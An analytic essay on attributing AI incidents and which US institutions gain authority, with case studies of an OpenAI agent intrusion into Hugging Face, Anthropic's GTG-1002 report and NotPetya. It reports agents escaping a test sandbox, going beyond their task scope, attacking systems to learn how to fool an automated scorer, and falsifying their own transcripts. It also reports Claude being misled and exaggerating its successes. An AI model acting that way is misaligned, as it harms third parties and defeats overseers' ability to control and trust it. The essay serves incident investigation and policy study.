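# Attribution of an AI incident and which institution it empowers

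## What does it mean to attribute an AI incident, and how could that move control?

Attribution of an AI incident is a finding about who or what caused a harm involving an AI system. The finding can be public or secret, and it can name a foreign government, a criminal, a company or the AI system itself. The term comes from cybersecurity, where investigators have long traced break-ins to the people behind them. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, make this harder because they can break into a computer or stop a service without a person operating them at the time.

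American intelligence agencies, police, regulators and courts each hold powers that apply to only some culprits. Sanctions usually need a foreign target, and a prosecution needs a defendant. Who is blamed for an incident might therefore also determine which of these bodies gains authority over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. There are decent reasons to doubt this hypothesis.

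### One incident, three findings

In a hypothetical case, several hundred AI agents enter the network of a chain of nine hospitals one night, lock the pharmacy and imaging systems, and wipe the backups. Ambulances have to go elsewhere for six days.

An AI incident can be attributed in three ways, which can give different answers that are all correct. Technical attribution traces the incident to particular machines, accounts, software or AI models. Here investigators find that the agents used an American company's model, ran on rented servers in Virginia, and got in through a maintenance account belonging to the hospitals' software supplier. Political attribution is a government's public statement that a named state or group is responsible. In this case, the White House announces that a foreign intelligence service sent the agents. Legal responsibility is a finding under law that someone must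 answer for the harm. Two years later, a jury decides that the supplier owes the hospitals damages because it never changed a default password.

Much of this distinction goes back to *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), an article by Rid and Buchanan, two scholars of war studies at King's College London. The article divides attribution into a tactical level (how the intrusion happened), an operational level (the attack's overall design and what sort of attacker fits it) and a strategic level (who is responsible and why they did it). It treats legal responsibility separately, in a comparison with an ordinary criminal case, which a jury decides.

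They argue that uncertainty tends to grow as analysts move from technical questions to political ones. Analysts can often use forensic traces to answer a narrow question, such as how the intruder got in. Motive leaves few traces, so they have to form hypotheses about it and test them. In the hospital case, investigators might prove from the logs which account the agents used and still not know who rented the servers.

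The three findings also have different standards of proof. A criminal jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil jury usually needs only to find a claim more likely than not. A president naming a foreign state has to meet neither standard. A government may also know the culprit and keep quiet, so Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treats when a state should name an attacker as a separate decision.

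For Rid and Buchanan, the ultimate goal of attribution was to identify an organisation or government, on the assumption that somebody had directed the code. This part of their scheme fits AI agents less well, because investigators may not find anyone who directed the agent.

### Four culprits and the institutions they point to

A finding can point to four kinds of culprit, each with a natural home in the US government:

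- A foreign state points to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, and to the departments that run sanctions and export controls.
- A domestic criminal points to the FBI and the Justice Department. Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), already tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.
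- A negligent developer points to the courts, where victims sue, and to regulators. The same order disclaims any federal licensing of AI models, which leaves more of this ground to courts and states.
- An autonomous model points nowhere in particular.

The government calls the last kind a "control incident." NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines this as an incident in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. To call something a control incident, an investigator must therefore first rule out a hidden attacker, which is hard. The document's ten practices, which include notifying the government, are voluntary.

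The other boundaries are also unclear. States can hide behind hackers they do not employ, a problem that *Honing Cyber Attribution* discusses, so an apparent criminal may be a foreign state's contractor. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the work still to be done.

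We can keep the technical facts of the hospital case fixed (the American model, the Virginia servers, the maintenance account) and change only what else investigators learn.

Suppose intercepted messages show that foreign intelligence officers rented the servers through a front company. The NSA probably holds those messages. Its analysts brief the president, who can answer with sanctions or a military cyber operation, and most of the evidence stays secret. Afterwards the NSA could plausibly ask for early access to every model capable of such an attack.

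If the evidence were a payment record instead of the messages, and it led to a man in Ohio who wanted a ransom, the FBI would take over. Prosecutors would charge him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and would have to show their evidence to the defendant and a jury. The Justice Department would want Congress to give it access to records, perhaps by requiring AI companies to log what customers' agents do and to hand over the logs when served with a warrant.

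Or perhaps nobody attacked the hospitals. The supplier was using the agents for routine maintenance, and the agents' developer had sold them despite seeing them lock systems and wipe backups in testing. The hospitals sue, and a judge orders the developer to produce its test results. If the court awards damages under existing law, it gains no new power, because it is using authority it already had. The courts gain power if the ruling creates a new duty for AI developers, and a regulator gains power if a legislature writes that duty into a statute.

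In the last version, another company was running the agents on a task unrelated to the hospitals, and they found the maintenance account and used it without any instruction. Prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone intended the harm. The NSA could claim the case because of the model's hacking ability, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, could claim it because hospitals are part of that infrastructure. The hospitals' lawyers would argue that the company was careless because its agents got into the hospitals' systems. The same logs can support either "the model did it" or "the company let it happen," and the choice between them matters a good deal to the company.

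### What counts as a gain

Officials often look powerful in the week after a disaster, so a comparison between cases needs something firmer than prominence. Institutional gain has four parts, each of which an observer can check against the position on the day before the incident, and a fifth measure that applies to all of them:

- Legal authority: can the institution now do something that it could not lawfully do before?
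- Money or staff: did its budget or headcount rise, and by how much?
- Compulsory access to information: must companies hand over data or models, with a penalty for refusing?
- The lead role: does it direct the response, or do others merely consult it?
- Duration: how long did each of these last?

An agency can gain one part of control without the others. It may take the lead for a month but receive no money, or gain a permanent legal right to receive reports but no staff to read them. Losses are also part of the shift in control, since one agency's new power may previously have belonged to another.

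### Four rival accounts

The simplest account is that the culprit's identity determines which institutions gain power. TaoSecurity's blog post *Five Reasons Attribution Matters* (2014) argues that law enforcement, legislation, diplomacy and sanctions all require attribution, so a finding makes particular tools available to the institutions that use them. The post acknowledges that governments can still fund programmes to reduce vulnerabilities without knowing who attacked. An agency like CISA could therefore grow whoever was to blame. If this account is right, similar incidents with different culprits should strengthen different institutions.

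Another possibility is that power goes to whoever holds the evidence or speaks first. Rid and Buchanan argued that states with capable intelligence agencies attribute attacks better than even very capable private firms, because they can add intercepted calls, informants and satellite images to the forensic record. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a set of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. The Defense Department joined in early 1999, and investigators eventually drew on sources well beyond the digital traces to blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty. If this account is right, the same well-informed agency should gain power across many incidents, whether the culprit is a state, a gang or a piece of software. This account is hard to separate from the first when an intelligence agency both finds a foreign culprit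 and benefits from the finding, so the most useful cases for comparing them are those in which one body holds the evidence and the blame points to another.

On a more cynical reading, blame merely justifies what an institution already wanted. Rid and Buchanan give this some support. They warned that analysts and managers may produce the findings their superiors expect, and imagined Saudi investigators blaming Iran on thin evidence for a hack by local Shia activists. Their slogan, "attribution is what states make of it", also seems to fit, although they meant it as a claim about skill and political stakes, not an accusation of bad faith. The reading can be tested by checking whether a draft bill or budget request existed before the incident. If it did, and it passed afterwards almost unchanged, the finding was probably more an occasion for the measure than its cause.

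Several institutions may also gain at the same time, because a frightened legislature spends freely and because one incident can have a foreign sponsor, a criminal operator and a careless supplier. This can be true alongside any of the other three accounts, but it contradicts the idea that control simply moves from one body to another.

The amount of damage an incident does complicates all four. Investigators put more effort into incidents that do more damage, as Rid and Buchanan noted, and legislators presumably do the same. If an institution gains a lot of power after a foreign attack, the reason may be the size of the harm and have little to do with the attacker being foreign.

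### The starting position in late 2026

The NSA had gained a role in frontier AI before any incident like the hospital case. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), part of the motive was the April release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws in software. Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found one substantive difference, which was that the signed order cut the period of government access before release from 90 days to 30.

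For the voluntary review, agencies build a classified set of tests of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model reaches the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

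The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. The public cannot provide that check because the White House has not released enough information. An official said in August that the framework was complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The order that set out the NSA's role came before those intrusions, so they cannot explain why the NSA was given that role.

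Other bodies received smaller or more awkward roles. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and patch software flaws. CISA issues binding security directives to civilian agencies. The National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cyber policy, coordinates and advises but does not decide which models are covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding for fiscal year 2027. CISA took on its new duties after losing a third of its staff, and the Brennan Center reported that the White House wanted to cut the agency's budget by a further $700 million.

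By the measure above, the NSA gained a new power of designation and a leading role in June 2026, but no new money and no compulsory access. These gains may not last, because a later president can cancel the order. President Biden's main AI order, signed in October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months.

"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. The Brennan Center argued that developers know they could face a backlash if they release a model without government approval. In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A statute requiring both would add some of the compulsion that the order lacks.

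As the NSA's role grew, the government's civilian testing centre lost influence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small Commerce Department office that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and to publish where possible. The centre became CAISSI in the autumn, after Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence"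 instead of "artificial intelligence".

The pause was only partial. The centre's news page, maintained by its parent institute, NIST, has since carried an assessment of one Chinese model, an item on another and the October guidance on control incidents. But in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described an office with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

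For attribution, losing published tests matters more than the reporting line. After a real hospital outage, the victims' lawyers would want to know whether the model had behaved that way before. The developer would have its own test results, and the NSA might have classified ones. A public evaluation from the Commerce Department would have been the easiest for anyone else to check.

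## Who holds the evidence needed to identify the cause of an AI incident?

Private companies hold most of the evidence. A victim can see what happened on its own machines, and a developer can often see what people asked its model to do and how the model went about it. Neither can normally see the other's records, and a regulator starts without either set. Below, "weights" means the numbers that make up a trained model, and "reasoning records" means the text a model writes while working through a task.

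| Evidence | Usual holder | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System logs | The victim | When the intruder got in, what it touched, often whether it was automated | Which model it was, who ran it and why |
| Prompts, outputs and reasoning records | The developer, if it hosts the model | What people asked for, and whether the model took the harmful step unprompted | Who the customer really was |
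| Model weights | The developer | Whether the model behaves the same way when tested again | Whether it did so on the day |
| Account and computing records | Cloud providers | Which account rented the machines, and who paid | Whether the account holder was a front, or the victim of a theft |
| Intercepted communications | Intelligence agencies | Who gave the orders | Often everything, to anyone without a security clearance |

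A model's reasoning records are probably the best evidence of whether someone instructed it to act or it acted on its own, but they are not conclusive because they may leave out what actually drove it. Older cyber cases have no real counterpart to these records, since human hackers seldom write down their motives as they work.

When a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, the developer does not hold most of the evidence listed in its row of the table. Whoever runs the model has the prompts and reasoning, and that may be the attacker. Investigators can still test the public weights to learn what the model can do, but not to learn who was using it. For that they would have to rely on cloud records and intercepted communications, which favours police with warrants and intelligence agencies.

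### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an intruder had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. From more than 17,000 logged events, the company concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire attack. It did not know which model powered the agents, which could have run on a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or on an open-weight model. The company reported the incident to law enforcement.

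The victim's logs were enough to establish how the attack worked and that software was running it, but not who was behind it. The evidence was consistent with a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

Hugging Face first tried to process the logs with commercial AI models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, which it could run on its own machines.

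The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped the isolated test environment and reached the public internet on 8 July. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

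OpenAI had seen related behaviour for weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Nobody outside the company could have known any of this at the time, though it bears on whether the attack was foreseeable.

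OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the incident on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to odd activity on the company's own research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up. While investigating, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

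That match settled the question, and OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July, five days after the victim's disclosure.

Accounts differ on who discovered the attack. OpenAI's admission credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and gives an account between these two, in which OpenAI investigated, asked for the credentials to be revoked, and learned of the attack from the reply. The technical report fits Willison's account best, since OpenAI found the files itself but needed Hugging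 Face's records to know what they meant.

Attribution took only five days, partly through luck. The 19 July alert was set off by a separate incident, in which agents had been breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company found evidence of the Hugging Face attack while cleaning up. If someone had instead run an open-weight model on rented servers, no developer would have had records to match with Hugging Face's. The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked readers to imagine a Chinese company's model in OpenAI's place and thought the result would have been an international crisis, though Hugging Face's logs from the first few days might have looked much the same.

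### Motive and scale

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted OpenAI to release details, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face published first, on 29 July. Its technical timeline, which Schneier quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Some of the evidence came from logs that Hugging Face had recovered, while fighting off the intrusion, from a third party's computing environment that the agents were using as a base.

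Hugging Face inferred from these records that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. The inference was sensible because the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. OpenAI had given the same motive on 21 July.

The reasoning records pointed elsewhere. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, came from two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with the reasoning included, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task.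 What worried them was the automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. (OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the simpler cheat would have succeeded.)

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still described agents looking for solutions online. METR's account seems better supported on this point because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept attacking.

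In its review, METR also counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack, about 95% of them running on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The most important finding for attribution was about the agents' instructions, because whether the attack counts as a control incident depends on them. METR found that the task instructions limited agents to one specified flaw in the target software, and that agents recognised the attack was out of scope before joining it. Agents took assignments from one another, and some may have treated these as instructions, but nothing in METR's account suggests that a person ordered the attack. Hugging Face could not have established this from its own logs, however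 good they were.

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not published the exact prompt. Outsiders therefore have METR's description of the instructions but cannot read the instructions themselves.

It is harder to establish why the agents were inclined to behave this way. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found cases in which it had rewarded a model for getting around restrictions. This explanation is plausible, and fairly credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI. But OpenAI holds the training records, and METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in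 training.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The review was independent in the sense that METR took no payment, although it did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR was candid about the other limits:

- OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first signs in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its internal investigation was also out of scope.
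- The researchers could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They could read what it did in July but could not test what it would do under other conditions.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions. One passage that METR did flag concerned how the research model was trained and used.
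- There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught it making errors, and could not rule out that it had lied.

I would add the agents' tampering with their own records, which has an obvious bearing on any future case.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests in which the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler tampering. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered output in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the two are describing different logs.

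### Anthropic and GTG-1002

Eight months before the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had carried out an AI-run attack. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group, which Anthropic had detected in mid-September and called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

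The report explained the stages of the campaign and how the operators had misled Claude into thinking it was doing legitimate security testing. It also said that Claude had exaggerated its successes to the operators. But it did not name the victims or give the evidence connecting the accounts to the Chinese government. It contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders use to look for the same intruder. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised that omission.

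Anthropic's finding has two parts that deserve different levels of trust. Anthropic hosts the model, so it was well placed to know that Claude had done the work and what the operators had typed. Knowing who employed those operators is much harder, and outsiders had only the company's stated confidence to go on. Anthropic may have had good reason not to publish its evidence, since doing so could show a spy agency how it got caught. Still, Anthropic published only its own conclusion, and that conclusion was about someone else. In the Hugging Face case, a victim and a developer with different interests compared records and reached the same answer, and the developer was admitting fault.

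### Who can demand the evidence

Almost everything the public learned about the Hugging Face intrusion came from companies that chose to publish it. State attorneys general tried to compel more disclosure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand from 15 states, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, in late August. California issued its own a month later, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* said California wanted details of model security and risks, and cited reports that a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

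California's complaint alleges that the subpoenas produced only public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders describing selected incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state then sued over alleged unfair business practices and public nuisance.

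OpenAI disputes that it is hiding information. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it pointed to its technical report, the independent review and its notices to affected organisations, and said that every major AI lab faced the same problem. Both sides could be right on the facts, because a company can publish a great deal about one incident and very little about eighty others.

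The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because the opening allegations do not define a loss of control. It could include agents that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as serious break-ins. OpenAI had said in late July that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. For comparison, METR had documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests outsiders see only a fraction of what happens in testing.

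Incident-reporting laws would be of limited help. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the law's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face intrusion caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether agents trying to fool an automated scorer meet that description.

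New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It is less clear how far these powers cover a research model that a company never puts on the market, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

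The United States once had something closer to a standing investigator, the Cyber Safety Review Board. This board of officials and private experts began work in 2022 and examined major intrusions, including the 2023 theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud service. It had no subpoena power and relied on cooperation. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The published accounts of the Hugging Face investigation mention no federal body doing the same job.

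METR has proposed that companies track incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with enough access to run the models and analyse the training data. METR had neither kind of access in its own review. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could also decline to invite anyone. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging future invitations affected some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

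The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, is one model for giving AI incident investigators compulsory access to evidence. It can subpoena evidence, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Similar protection for AI incident reports might make developers more willing to talk to investigators, but they would still worry about revealing trade secrets, the reason METR gave for several of OpenAI's redactions.

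## What did blaming Russia's military for NotPetya change?

NotPetya was malicious software that spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017 and wrecked the data on the computers it reached. In February 2018, nearly eight months later, the British and American governments blamed the Russian military. US Cyber Command, the part of the American military that defends its networks and attacks other countries', gained a good deal of authority that year. Most of that authority was either planned before the attack or a response to Russian interference in the 2016 election, so the case is weaker evidence that blaming a foreign state strengthens the military than the timing suggests.

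### The attack and the accusation

The attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and sent out NotPetya as a software update. Many firms that paid taxes in Ukraine used M.E.Doc, including local offices of foreign companies. Once inside a network, the malware spread on its own in two ways. It exploited a Windows flaw using EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the NSA had built and lost control of. It also collected passwords from each infected machine and tried them on others, which worked even on computers with Microsoft's fix for the flaw. Victims saw a ransom demand, but paying could not restore their files.

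The security firm ESET estimated that about 80% of the damage was in Ukraine (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million. CNN (2018) listed the drugmaker Merck, the food company Mondelez and FedEx among the other victims. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, later confirmed a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage.

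Investigators could have attributed the attack to Russia and also blamed the NSA for losing EternalBlue, M.E.Doc for its poor security, or the victims for not installing a fix that Microsoft had released in March. Each of these failures would have pointed to a different remedy.

On 15 February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* said that the attack had only posed as criminal, and that the country's National Cyber Security Centre thought the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. The White House followed within hours with a four-sentence statement that promised "international consequences". When asked what those would be, an official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves", according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’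 for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018).

Australia also blamed Russia the next day, after consulting the British and American governments (Taylor, 2018, *Australian Government attribution of the ‘NotPetya’ cyber incident to Russia*). Canada and New Zealand made similar statements. The British and American announcements included no forensic evidence, and the Russian embassy in London dismissed the accusation as "not backed by any evidence" (TASS, 2018, *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia*). Outsiders had to trust the governments, much as they later had to trust Anthropic about GTG-1002, although in this case several governments publicly endorsed the same conclusion.

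### What Cyber Command gained in 2018

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 2016 | A new law provides for Cyber Command to become a full combatant command |
| June 2017 | NotPetya spreads |
| August 2017 | Trump orders the command's elevation |
| February 2018 | The UK, the US and allies blame the Russian military |
| March 2018 | The US Treasury announces sanctions |
| May 2018 | The elevation takes effect |
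| August 2018 | Trump signs the defence act for fiscal 2019 and approves NSPM-13 |
| September 2018 | The Pentagon publishes its "defend forward" strategy |

*Memorandum on Elevation of the United States Cyber Command to a Unified Combatant Command* (Trump, 2017) put Cyber Command on the same level as the military's other top commands. Cyber Command had previously been under Strategic Command, and it took over that command's cyber responsibilities.

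NSPM-13 is a classified presidential memorandum that replaced an Obama-era directive, under which several agencies slowly reviewed significant operations. It let the president delegate defined powers to the Secretary of Defense so that the military could act faster. Under the accompanying strategy, "defend forward," the Pentagon would disrupt hostile activity at its source, on foreign networks, even when that activity fell well short of war.

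Congress contributed through two sections of the annual defence act. Section 1632 addressed a dispute within the government about secrecy. A covert action, meaning a secret operation that the United States intends to deny, normally needs a written presidential finding, but "traditional military activities" are exempt. Other agencies had apparently argued that secret cyber operations outside war zones did not qualify for the exemption, and the Pentagon had limited itself to operations it could carry out openly. Under Section 1632, such secret operations do qualify. Chesney (2018), in *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA*, described this as more a way to defeat an objection than a new grant of power.

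Section 1642 makes attribution a condition for action. The president and the Secretary of Defense must first determine that one of four states (Russia, China, North Korea or Iran) is behind an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" against the American government or public in cyberspace. They may then authorize Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional" measures on foreign networks to stop the attacks or discourage further ones. The section expressly includes attempts to influence American elections among these attacks.

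The determination does not have to be public, and nobody has to prove it to a court first. The Defense Department must report operations to congressional committees, but Chesney noted that outsiders would rarely learn whether the department had used the section. A public accusation like the one in February 2018 does not activate anything by itself.

Chesney called section 1642 a very narrow authorisation for the use of military force. He also thought it arguably unnecessary in law, because presidents already claim wide power to order limited military action without Congress. His point is fair, since Congress had already affirmed in the defence act for fiscal 2012 that the Pentagon could conduct offensive cyber operations at the president's direction, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Section 1642 added mostly political cover and pressure on a president whom Congress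 thought too passive.

Cyber Command won clearer legal authority, a higher rank and faster approval, but no compulsory access to companies' data. Section 1642 lets the Pentagon arrange to share threat information with private firms only "on a voluntary basis". House and Senate negotiators also removed an explicit authorisation of surveillance from the Senate's version. FCW's *Trump elevates CyberCom to combatant command status* (2017) had already mentioned an expanded budget and new purchasing powers six months before the White House publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya.

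### How much of it came from NotPetya

The elevation was already under way before NotPetya. The U.S. Code dates the underlying law to 23 December 2016, six months before the attack, and FCW reported that military leaders had submitted their plan by April 2017 and were waiting for a decision. NotPetya might have hurried the decision, but Trump's memorandum does not mention the attack.

It is harder to judge from dates whether the accusation led to the measures of August and September 2018, because they came after it. A secret finding can also influence officials before a public one does, and the *Washington Post* reported in January 2018 that the CIA had privately blamed Russian military hackers in November 2017. The stated reasons for these measures are better evidence than their dates.

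Those reasons are mostly about elections. In their explanation of section 1642, printed with U.S. Congress' *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), the negotiators criticize the executive branch's "passivity" towards Russian information operations, which congressional hearings had documented over the previous two years. They do not mention NotPetya. The Senate's original provision covered only Russia and would have had the Pentagon help social media companies find accounts run on Russia's behalf. That would not have stopped a malicious software update. The negotiators added the other three countries later.

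Section 1642 also fits NotPetya poorly. It requires an "ongoing" campaign against Americans, but NotPetya was a single attack, aimed mainly at Ukraine, that was long over when the White House blamed Russia. A lawyer could have tried to present it as part of a wider Russian campaign, but someone drafting a law in response to NotPetya probably wouldn't have included those requirements. Section 1636 of the same act is a similarly poor fit because its policy is to respond to foreign cyberattacks that target American interests and are meant to cause certain kinds of serious harm, and much of NotPetya's damage in the United States may have been accidental.

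Cyber Command's next actions support the same conclusion. Around the November 2018 midterm elections, it cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American social media accounts. This was the first operation publicly linked to the new powers. The *Washington Post* reported it the following February, and Trump later confirmed it.

NotPetya probably still helped sections 1632 and 1642 pass, though they would very likely have passed without it. The negotiators said they were disappointed with past responses to "adversary cyberattacks" in general, and the most expensive cyberattack on record probably contributed to that disappointment. The White House had also promised consequences, which made inaction harder to defend.

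The March sanctions have the clearest documented link to the attribution. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* cited the February attribution and held the Russian military directly responsible for NotPetya. But the announcement also covered election interference and intrusions into American infrastructure. The new restrictions were also modest, because the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and four of the six GRU officers on the new list had been under sanctions since December 2016.

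Prosecutors also used the finding. In October 2020 the Justice Department charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and other attacks, and said that three American victims had lost nearly $1 billion between them. A trial is unlikely while the officers stay in Russia. Still, the military, the Treasury and the FBI now all had work to do against the same culprit, and the Treasury and the FBI were using powers they already had.

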